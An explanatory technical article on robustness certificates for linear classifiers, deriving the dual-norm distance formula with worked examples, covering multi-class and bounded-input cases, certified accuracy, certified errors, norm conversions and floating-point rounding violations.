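# Robustness guarantees for linear classifiers and why they hold for one model only

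## What does a robustness guarantee for a classifier promise?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Mathematically, it is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as word counts or pixel intensities, and returns a label f(x). Small, well-chosen changes to x can often change the label even though a human would see no relevant difference. The altered input is then called an adversarial example. A robustness guarantee is a proof that changes to x below a certain size cannot change the label.

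NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988 and credits two groups with showing in 2004 that linear spam filters had adversarial examples. In 2013, two other groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke a large share of them. In one study that NIST describes, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 existing defences. This record is a large part of the case for proofs, since a defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against a new one.

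### Linear classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives a score w·x + b. With two classes, the sign of the score decides the prediction. With several classes, the model computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay fixed. The target model, meaning the model that someone attacks or certifies, is the trained function with these particular weights. It is not a model family ("linear classifiers") or a training recipe, either of which can yield many different functions.

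The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For a two-class linear classifier, it consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. These points form a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more, whereas the boundary of a neural network can bend.

A perturbation, written δ, is a change that someone adds to the input, so that the classifier receives x + δ in place of x. To call a perturbation small, one needs a way of measuring it, and mathematicians call such a measure a norm. Three norms cover most of the literature. Take an input with two features and the perturbation δ = (3, −4), which raises one feature by 3 and lowers the other by 4:

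- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 7, the distance a pedestrian would walk on a grid of streets.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, here 4.

For images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the ℓ∞ norm as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many change. Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker can make a large change to one pixel or small changes to many. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, its whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

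The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The perturbation (3, −4) has size 4 under ℓ∞, 5 under ℓ2 and 7 under ℓ1, so a limit of 4.5 permits it only under ℓ∞. The norm and the limit together define the set of permitted perturbations, which is the threat model of a robustness claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more broadly, to include what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows about the model. Those matter a great deal when one tests a defence by attacking it, but they don't affect a proof that covers the whole set, because such a proof holds however the attacker arrives at a perturbation.

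### The minimal adversarial distance and its two bounds

Fix a model f, an input x and a norm. The minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

d(x; f) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

The minimisation runs over δ and nothing else. Both x and f are inputs to the calculation, and a different choice of either can give a different number. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write the definition in the same way, with the classifier named inside the symbol for the distance. (Strictly, a perturbation of exactly this size may land on the boundary without crossing it, and a mathematician would write "infimum" for "minimum". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their perturbations by 2 percent to get across.)

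For example, suppose a linear classifier f has one feature and predicts "positive" above 3 and "negative" below. For the input x = 5, the minimal adversarial distance is 2, the distance from x to the boundary. A closed formula gives this distance for any linear classifier. Calculating it exactly is usually infeasible for neural networks, so researchers try to find upper and lower bounds on it.

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal distance. If a perturbation of size 2.5 flips the label, the minimal distance is at most 2.5, and it may well be lower because the attack need not have found the smallest perturbation. This bound can be far too high. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same small network for recognising handwritten digits. The average perturbation, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, was 0.20 for their own attack, 0.25 for an older optimisation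 method and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. An evaluator who ran only the single-step attack would have put the network's robustness at about five times the upper bound given by the best of the three.

A failed attack does not establish a bound on robustness. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that another technique might still find an adversarial example that the first one missed.

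The lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation smaller than some size r, the certified radius, changes the model's prediction on x. In the toy case, a proof that no perturbation smaller than 1.5 changes the prediction is a valid certificate with a radius of 1.5, even though the true distance is 2. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that lower bounds are hard to find, whereas any successful attack gives an upper bound.

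A certificate requires a proof that holds for every point in the region, and the same paper also shows how easily something without such a proof can pass for one. Weng and colleagues first prove a lower bound, which divides the gap between the winning score and a rival's score by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink as the input moves. For a large network nobody knows this rate, so they estimate it from gradients at randomly sampled points and call the result the CLEVER score. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gave a counterexample in which a staircase function in front of a fragile network rounds every input to one of a few hundred levels. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are almost surely zero and the model gets the score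 of a constant function, which is extremely robust, even though the model is still highly sensitive to its input. A pure staircase breaks the smoothness condition behind CLEVER, but Goodfellow shows that replacing the jumps with steep ramps has nearly the same effect.

There is often a gap between a sound lower bound and a sound upper bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured this gap for ten images of handwritten digits. On both normally and adversarially trained networks, attacks succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. The true distance lies somewhere between the two, but neither method determines it exactly.

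When the two bounds meet, the certificate is exact, meaning that its radius equals the minimal adversarial distance. Lee and colleagues describe every certificate as sufficient for robustness and an exact one as also necessary, so that a successful perturbation exists just beyond its radius. Their example of an exact certificate is the ℓ2 distance between an input and a linear classifier's boundary. For small neural networks, brute computation can make the bounds meet. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started with adversarial examples from a strong attack on ten images of digits, then used a solver to search for the closest adversarial example to each image and prove that none was closer. Some runs reached the time limit before the solver finished.

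An exact guarantee can still have a small radius. For this reason, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the certified radii are tiny. A network may also be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it.

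### The guarantee, term by term

Written out in full, a certificate for a model f, an input x, a norm ‖·‖ and a radius r is this statement:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r:  f(x + δ) = f(x)

The guarantee covers every perturbation smaller than r, so a single one that changes the label refutes it, and testing a million that don't is not enough to prove it. An attack shows only that a label-changing perturbation exists, so one example is enough. Because the inequality used here is strict, the largest radius for which the guarantee is true is exactly d(x; f), the minimal adversarial distance.

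"For every" applies only to δ. The other terms, including the classifier f, are fixed. The equation compares f's output at the altered input with its output at the original. The statement includes no second model and nothing about f's architecture, training data or accuracy. Replacing f with another classifier g produces a new statement that needs its own proof, even if g returns the same label as f at x, because the guarantee also covers the inputs around x. Deriving the statement about g from the one about f would require a further premise relating the two functions.

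The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of asking whether changing a pixel would alter a network's label. This question has a definite yes-or-no answer for a given network and image. A formal method then returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The guarantee also does not depend on the true class of x. A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same under the perturbations it covers, whether or not that prediction is correct.

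### One input, a test set and a general method

Writers use "certified robustness" for at least three different things. The narrowest is the certificate for one input, as above.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly. Six of the nine have a certified radius of at least 0.5, and two of those six have a radius of at least 1.0. The model's certified accuracy is then 60 percent at radius 0.5 and 20 percent at radius 1.0. The misclassified image does not count toward certified accuracy, however large its radius. The 60 percent figure summarizes the whole test set and does not show whether a particular image has a certificate, so each new image has to be checked by computing its certificate.

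Like a single distance, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust has a lower and an upper bound. Certified accuracy can understate this share because the method fails to prove that some robust inputs are robust. Accuracy under attack can overstate it because attacks miss some adversarial examples. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its models, and accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy.

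A table of certified accuracies may mix several models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracies of 49 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0, 19 percent at 2.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. They picked the best setting for each radius, and the four figures come from three different classifiers. The classifier used at radius 0.5 has an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent, compared with 44 percent for the one used at 3.0.

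General procedures can also produce certificates for many models. Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a perturbation size, and either establishes robustness or returns "unknown"; a complete verifier also produces a counterexample whenever robustness fails. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest between such programs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, was entered in every benchmark. Each task in the contest specifies a network, a property to check (such as one image and one perturbation limit) and a time limit, so each proof applies only to the network in that task.

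Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, is more general still, since it assumes nothing about the original classifier f. It builds a new classifier g, which returns whichever label f gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The certificate covers only g, so f may still change its label within the certified radius, and a neural network often will. When f is a two-class linear classifier, however, Cohen and colleagues show that g is the same classifier as f and that their method recovers the exact distance to the boundary.

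## How is the distance computed for a linear classifier?

For a linear classifier f with weights w and constant b, the minimal adversarial distance has a closed formula:

d(x; f) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

The distance is the absolute value of the score at x divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score. It depends on the weights and on the norm used to measure perturbations, but not on x.

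For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 1), the score is 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so the classifier predicts "positive". To change the prediction, a perturbation must lower the score by at least 8. The formula gives the size of the smallest perturbation that does this. The proof shows that no smaller perturbation is enough and that some perturbation of this size is.

### Why no smaller perturbation is enough

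The score of the altered input splits into two parts:

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The first part is the original score. The second is the change, and it depends on δ alone, so a given perturbation changes the score by the same amount wherever x lies. The dual norm is the largest such change for perturbations of size one:

‖w‖* = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ = 1 }

Doubling a perturbation doubles its effect on the score. A perturbation of any size therefore satisfies

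|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* · ‖δ‖

To change the prediction, δ must move the score w·x + b to zero or past it, so |w·δ| ≥ |w·x + b|. Combining this with |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*. This bound certifies that no smaller perturbation can change the prediction.

To use the certificate, one must compute the dual norm ‖w‖*, and Hölder's inequality makes this easy for the common norms. The ℓp norm of a perturbation δ is (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. De Boor (2002), in the lecture notes *The (continuous) dual*, states the inequality as |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and lists the cases in which the two sides are equal. The dual of the ℓp norm is therefore the ℓq norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

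These pairs also have elementary explanations:

- Under ℓ∞, no feature moves by more than some amount t. Feature i then changes the score by at most |wᵢ|·t, and the total change is at most t times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w.
- Under ℓ1, all features share one budget of movement. A unit of movement in feature i changes the score by |wᵢ|, so no unit can achieve more than the largest absolute weight, which is the ℓ∞ norm of w.
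- Under ℓ2, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1.

In the example, the dual norms are 5 for ℓ2, 3 + 4 = 7 for ℓ∞ and 4 for ℓ1. Dividing the score of 8 by each gives distances of 1.6, 8/7 (about 1.14) and 2. The ℓ∞ distance is easy to check by hand. If both features change by less than 8/7, the score falls by less than 3·(8/7) + 4·(8/7) = 8, so it stays positive.

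### Why a perturbation of this size is enough

So far the formula is only a lower bound. To show that it is exact, we need to find a perturbation of that size that brings the score to zero.

Let u be a perturbation of size one that achieves the maximum in the definition of the dual norm, so that w·u = ‖w‖*. Now set

δ = −((w·x + b) / ‖w‖*) · u

Since u has size one, δ has size |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*. Adding δ to x changes the score by −(w·x + b), bringing it to zero. The same method works in any norm once we find u for that norm.

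| Norm of δ | ‖w‖* | Distance | Perturbation δ | Altered input | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) | (2.04, −0.28) | 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 8/7 | (−8/7, −8/7) | (13/7, −1/7) | 39/7 − 4/7 − 5 = 0 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2 | (0, −2) | (3, −1) | 9 − 4 − 5 = 0 |

The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, it runs parallel to w, perpendicular to the boundary. Under ℓ∞, every feature with a nonzero weight changes by the same amount, because moving a second feature as far as the first doesn't increase the norm. Under ℓ1, only the feature with the largest weight changes. Changing the first feature alone would also reach the boundary, but it would take a change of 8/3 instead of 2.

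De Boor's equality condition covers these cases and those between them. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the size of the best perturbation in feature i must be proportional to |wᵢ|^(q/p), and its sign must push the score in the desired direction. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the perturbation is parallel to w. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the changes to the features approach equal size. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. At p = 1 and p = ∞, the best perturbation need not be unique. For example, if two features tie for the largest weight, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can divide it between them in any proportion.

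All three perturbations in the table end exactly on the boundary, where the label depends on a convention. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) assigns boundary points to the positive class. Under that rule, a negative input changes label when it reaches the boundary, but a positive input such as (3, 1) has to move slightly past it.

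The division by ‖w‖* also removes an ambiguity in the score. Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score at x from 8 to 80, but it leaves the boundary where it was. The dual norm rises tenfold as well, so the distance does not change. A large score by itself therefore gives no information about robustness. (If every weight is zero, the score is constant, no perturbation can change the prediction, and the formula does not apply.)

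### Where the formula comes from

The use of this formula for separating planes goes back to *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997), which was not about attacks. Mangasarian wanted to find a plane between two sets of points that minimised the total distance from the misclassified points to the plane. Earlier methods had minimised surrogates for these distances. Mangasarian derived an explicit expression, valid for any norm, for the point on a plane nearest to a given point. The journal version appeared in *Operations Research Letters* in 1999.

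Evaluating the expression for a given plane takes a few operations, but finding the plane with the smallest total distance is much harder. Mangasarian shows that 2n linear programs solve this problem under ℓ1, where n is the number of features, but that a related decision problem is NP-complete for every other ℓp norm. This is strong evidence that no fast general method exists for those norms.

The point about surrogates is the same as the one about multiplying the weights by 10. The standard support vector machine chooses w to keep the two classes far apart. Mangasarian (2003) notes in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming* that it penalises errors in units of score. Dividing such an error by the dual norm of w turns it into a distance. The paper cites the 1999 article for the width of the strip between the planes where the score is +1 and −1.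 This width is 2/‖w‖* because the scores differ by 2.

The formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane is a standard result in functional analysis, the study of general spaces with norms. Cobzaş (2002), in *Phelps Type Duality Results in Best Approximation*, proves it in a few lines and calls it "a well-known formula". The proof also covers infinite-dimensional spaces, where the formula still holds but there may be no nearest point. With finitely many features, a nearest point always exists, and so does the unit perturbation u that the construction above needs.

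### Several classes

With several classes, write wₖ·x + bₖ for the score of class k and y for the predicted class. The prediction changes when some rival class k reaches the score of y. The gap between the two is

gₖ(x) = (w_y − wₖ)·x + (b_y − bₖ)

This gap is itself a linear score, with weights w_y − wₖ and constant b_y − bₖ. The two-class formula therefore gives the distance at which k draws level with y, and the minimal adversarial distance is the smallest of these:

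d(x; f) = min over k ≠ y of gₖ(x) / ‖w_y − wₖ‖*

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives the formula in this form for linear classifiers with unbounded inputs.

The minimum over pairs is exact, even though each pairwise calculation ignores the remaining classes. Any perturbation that changes the prediction must close the gap between y and at least one rival, so its size is at least the distance for that rival, and hence at least the minimum. Conversely, moving x by the minimum distance toward the nearest rival's boundary makes that rival tie with y. A slightly longer step in the same direction puts the rival above y, which changes the prediction even if a third class scores higher still.

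Adding a third class, C, to the example shows how the minimum works. Class A keeps the weights and constant from before, and class B always has a score of 0, so comparing A with B is the original two-class problem.

| Class | Weights | Constant | Score at (3, 1) | Gap to A | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | −5 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 8/7 | 2 |
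| C | (3, 0) | −8 | 1 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The weight difference between A and C is (0, 4), which has norm 4 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so C's three distances are equal. The minimal adversarial distance is 1.6 in ℓ2, 8/7 in ℓ∞ and 1.75 in ℓ1. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the boundary with B is nearest, although B has the lowest score of the three classes. Checking only the runner-up, C, would give 1.75 in ℓ2, which overstates the robustness of the prediction. In ℓ1, the boundary with C is nearest, and the perturbation (0, −1.75) moves the input to (3, −0.75), where A and C both score 1. The class that an attacker can reach with the smallest perturbation therefore depends on the norm as well as on the scores.

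The denominator must contain the norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. Bounding each class's score separately is also valid, but the resulting distance can be much smaller than the true one. In the example, the score of A changes by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 movement and that of C by at most 3, so separate bounds guarantee only that the gap of 7 stays open up to a distance of 7/8. The true distance to the boundary with C is twice as large, because the two worst cases cannot happen together. Both classes have the same weight on the first feature, so moving that feature leaves the gap unchanged.

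Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derive the same formula from a more general theorem in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For any classifier whose scores vary smoothly, they prove a lower bound on the distance, of the kind behind the CLEVER score, using the rate of change over a region around x. For a linear classifier, this rate is the same everywhere and equals ‖w_y − wₖ‖*, and they note that the bound is then exact.

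### Inputs with limits

Many features have a limited range. A word count is never negative, and a pixel has a darkest and a brightest level. Suppose both coordinates in the two-class example must stay between 0 and 4. The three perturbations found above all push the second coordinate below 0, so the attacker can no longer use any of them.

The old distances are still valid certificates. If no perturbation smaller than 2 changes the prediction, then no permitted perturbation smaller than 2 changes it either. But the certificates may no longer be exact, because the nearest permitted adversarial example can be further away.

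A perturbation that is cut off at the limit may no longer change the label. The ℓ1 perturbation leads to (3, −1), and raising the second coordinate to 0 gives (3, 0), where the score is 4 and the label is still "positive". Hein and Andriushchenko observe that the main attack methods of the time handled limits by clipping in this way. Their own method includes the limits in the minimisation.

For ℓ1, Hein and Andriushchenko find the solution with a greedy procedure:

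1. Sort the features by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
2. Move the first feature as far as its limits allow in the direction that lowers the score, which is down for a positive weight and up for a negative one.
3. Go on to the next feature and do the same, until the score would reach zero or pass it.
4. Shorten the last move so that the score is exactly zero.

In the example, the second feature has the larger weight, 4, but can fall by only 1 before it reaches 0. That lowers the score from 8 to 4. The first feature has weight 3, so it must fall by 4/3 to lower the score by the remaining 4. The perturbation is therefore (−4/3, −1), with ℓ1 size 7/3, and the score at the altered input (5/3, 0) is 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. The limits on the features raise the distance from 2 to 7/3.

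To see why the greedy order is optimal, suppose a solution moved a feature with a small weight while one with a larger weight still had room. Shifting a little of the movement to the feature with the larger weight would lower the score further at the same ℓ1 size, so a smaller perturbation would have been enough. Hein and Andriushchenko call the result "basically obvious" and then derive it formally with linear programming.

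The other two norms need a different search, but it is still a search for a single number. Under ℓ∞, every feature moves by t, or to its limit if that is closer, and t increases until the score is zero. In the example, the second feature reaches its limit after moving 1, so 3t + 4 = 8 and the distance is t = 4/3, compared with 8/7 without limits. Under ℓ2, feature i moves by λ|wᵢ|, or to its limit if that is closer, and λ increases until the score is zero. The second feature again moves 1 and the first moves 4/3, so the distance is √(16/9 + 1) = 5/3, compared with 1.6 without limits. In this example, the nearest altered input is (5/3, 0) under all three norms, but in general it can differ between norms.

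As t or λ increases, the score falls along a straight line between the values at which features reach their limits. To find where the score crosses zero, one can sort these values, find the segment that contains the crossing and solve one linear equation. With d features, this takes on the order of d log d operations, mostly for sorting. Hein and Andriushchenko work with inputs between 0 and 1, as is usual for images, but the method works for any range. With several classes, one solves the problem once for each rival class and keeps the smallest distance.

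Sometimes no perturbation within the input limits can change the label. If both coordinates had to stay between 1 and 4, for example, the lowest possible score would be 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the classifier would predict "positive" for every permitted input. The formula without limits would still give 1.6, 8/7 and 2, which are correct lower bounds, but the actual distance would be infinite.

### From one input to a whole test set

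Because the distance is so easy to compute, finding a linear classifier's certified accuracy takes little more work than finding its ordinary accuracy. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) describes the calculation for models that first compress an image x into a shorter list of numbers Wx and then apply a linear classifier with weights u. Together, the two steps form a linear classifier with weights Wᵀu, so dividing by the dual norm of Wᵀu, rather than u, gives a radius in terms of changes to the image itself.

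For two classes, the true label is +1 or −1. The score times the label is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. Dividing this product by the dual norm of the weights gives a signed distance. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs whose signed distance is at least r.

Suppose the test set for the example classifier consists of two positive inputs, (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two negative inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their scores are 8, 2, −5 and 1. The classifier mislabels the last input, and the signed ℓ2 distances are 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 and −0.2. Ordinary accuracy is 75 percent. Certified accuracy is 50 percent at radius 0.5, 25 percent at radius 1.5, and zero beyond 1.6. The distances do not depend on the radius, so one pass over the data gives the certified accuracy at every radius.

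With two classes and no limits on the inputs, changing the norm multiplies every distance by the same factor, because the dual norm is the same for every input. In the example, each ℓ∞ distance is 5/7 of the corresponding ℓ2 distance, so certified accuracy is 25 percent up to a radius of 8/7 under ℓ∞, instead of 1.6 under ℓ2. With more classes, the factor can vary between inputs, because different inputs can have different nearest rival classes and each pair of classes has its own dual norm. A model with ten classes has 45 pairs, and the dual norm for each pair needs to be computed only once.

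For a linear classifier, the certificate and the best attack give the same distance, so certified accuracy equals the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust (in exact arithmetic, and excluding inputs whose distance is exactly the stated radius). Subtracting this share from 100 percent gives what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the robust loss, except that they define it over the whole data distribution. A test set only estimates this loss, and the proofs for individual test inputs do not remove the sampling error.

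Steunou and colleagues call their certificates exact, but they prove only that perturbations smaller than the certified distance cannot change the prediction. The explicit perturbations given earlier show that no larger distance can be certified.

### Why ℓ∞ distances shrink when weights spread out

For a fixed score, the ℓ∞ distance depends on the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm), which can be large even when every weight is small. For a weight vector with d features and an ℓ2 norm of 1, the ℓ1 norm ranges from 1 to √d. It is 1 when one feature has all the weight, and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances are then equal. When the weight is spread evenly, each feature has a weight of 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm is d · (1/√d) = √d and the ℓ∞ distance is the ℓ2 distance divided by √d. The example is close to the even case, with a ratio of ℓ1 norm to ℓ2 norm of 7/5 = 1.4 against a maximum of √2 ≈ 1.41.

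The effect is slight with two features but much larger with images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and √784 = 28. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, with a square root of about 388. If a linear classifier with evenly spread weights has an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 on such an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, its ℓ∞ distance is about 0.0026. That is roughly two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Each change would be invisible, but all 150,528 push the score in the same direction.

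Part of this effect comes from the threat model. An ℓ∞ limit of fixed size permits more total change as the number of features grows, whereas an ℓ2 limit does not. The ℓ1 norm behaves in the opposite way. With evenly spread weights, the largest weight is 1/√d, so the ℓ1 distance is √d times the ℓ2 distance. The same classifier can therefore look fragile under ℓ∞ and robust under ℓ1.

The ℓ∞ distance can stay the same as the number of features d grows, because the score can grow as fast as the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Suppose that b = 0, every feature has the value 0.1 and every weight is 1/√d. The score is then 0.1·√d and the ℓ1 norm is √d. Dividing the score by the norm gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 for any d. The distance shrinks when the norm grows faster than the score, as happens when many features have a nonzero weight but add little to the score.

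This suggests making most of the weights zero. Steunou and colleagues compress images with a matrix W that has many zero entries, and argue that this sparsity reduces the dual norms of Wᵀu and so enlarges the certified radii. Their lemma shows only that smaller columns in W lower an upper bound on the dual norms, so the norms themselves may not fall. If u = (1, 1) and one column of W is (1, −1), the two entries cancel and that pixel has no influence on the score, but setting the −1 to zero gives the pixel a weight of 1. The radius is also the ratio of the score to the dual norm, so a sparser model is more robust on a given input only if its score there shrinks by a smaller factor than its dual norm.

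## What can still go wrong for the model that was certified?

A linear classifier can give wrong answers on certified inputs even if its certificate is exact and the proof is correct.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

A certificate does not depend on the true class, so a wrong prediction can have a large radius. For example, the earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the input (4, 4) a score of 23 and predicts "positive". If the true class is negative, this prediction is wrong, but its ℓ2 distance from the decision boundary is 4.6, almost three times the distance for (3, 1), which the classifier labels correctly. The certificate then proves that no perturbation smaller than 4.6 will correct the mistake. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true class at prediction time, and that no current method comes close to this.

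Certified errors, which are wrong predictions that have a certificate, can be common. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a neural network on HIGGS, a two-class task from particle physics with 500,000 test inputs. The network classified 71.9 percent of them correctly. At the chosen radius, 82.9 percent of the inputs had a certificate in exact arithmetic. This included 62.7 percent that were classified correctly and 20.2 percent that were certified errors, so 72 percent of the network's mistakes had a certificate. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, certified errors made up only 0.3 percent of the test set.

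A prediction can also be right at x and wrong nearby. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) presents an algorithm that alters images of digits, within a network's certified radius, until people see a different digit. The certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same, so the label is now wrong. A larger radius is an improvement only if the true class stays the same throughout it. In the extreme case, a classifier whose weights are all zero has an infinite radius everywhere. On a test set with equal numbers of two classes, its certified accuracy is 50 percent at every radius.

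### A radius depends on how one measures change

An ℓ2 certificate implies certificates in other norms, but they can be much weaker. Suppose an attacker moves each of d features by t. This perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of t and an ℓ2 size of √(d·t²) = t√d, which is the largest ℓ2 size that any perturbation of ℓ∞ size t can have. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. Nothing larger follows from r alone, because a linear classifier with evenly spread weights has exactly this ℓ∞ distance. The same reasoning gives the other conversions:

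| Norm of the certificate with radius r | Implied ℓ1 radius | Implied ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
| ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

Murray used the ℓ2-to-ℓ∞ conversion to compare an ℓ2 certifier with an ℓ∞ tool, and noted that the ℓ∞ tool then had a weaker guarantee to prove. For digit images with 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.011, or 2.7 brightness levels out of 255. For CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, with 3,072 features, a radius of 0.141 becomes 0.0025, or about two thirds of one level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the converted CIFAR-10 certificate covers no image in that format except the original.

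This loss is avoidable for a linear classifier, because the distance formula gives the exact ℓ∞ distance directly. If one feature has all the weight, the conversion would understate that distance by a factor of √d.

Some changes that people barely notice are large in all three norms. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel can change many pixel values by a lot. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far. They scale each greyscale image to a total brightness of 1, so moving the whole picture one pixel to the right gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.

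For a linear classifier, the ℓ1 formula also gives a certificate for this distance. Moving an amount m of brightness from pixel i to a neighbouring pixel j changes the score by m(wⱼ − wᵢ). Every rearrangement of the image is a series of such steps, and the distance is the sum of the amounts moved in each step. One unit of distance can therefore change the score by at most the largest difference in weight between two neighbouring pixels. Dividing the score by this difference gives the certified radius.

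This radius is smaller than it needs to be, because the calculation also allows steps that remove more brightness from a pixel than it has, and the result would not be an image. Wegel and colleagues exclude such results and solve the remaining optimisation problem, which gives the exact distance. In their example, with one linear classifier and one image, this made the radius about 1.6 times as large. A certificate based on the ℓ2 norm was worse by a factor of about 10. The gain from excluding impossible images depends on the image and the weights.

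### Computers round the numbers in the proof

The proof of the distance formula uses real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, about 7 in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format, and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The computed radius can therefore be slightly larger than the true distance, so an adversarial example can exist within the certified radius.

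In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such examples under two rules for counting a violation. Under the "weak threat model", the perturbation's size as measured by ordinary software must not exceed the certified radius. Because the software also rounds, the true size may be slightly larger. Under the "strong threat model", an upper bound on the true size must not exceed the radius.

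| Model | Certificate | Violations, weak | Violations, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 features | Exact formula | Over 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits | Exact formula | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Neural network, 100 hidden units | Mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | Not tested |
| Neural network, 1 hidden unit | β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |

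If the certificates held, every violation rate would be zero. The digit classifiers were support vector machines trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with one model for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Of these models, 44 had at least one violation under the weak rule, and 11 did under the strong rule. For random classifiers, the violation rate under the weak rule rises with the number of features and then levels off near 50 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that rounding is effectively random, so the computed radius is too large about half the time.

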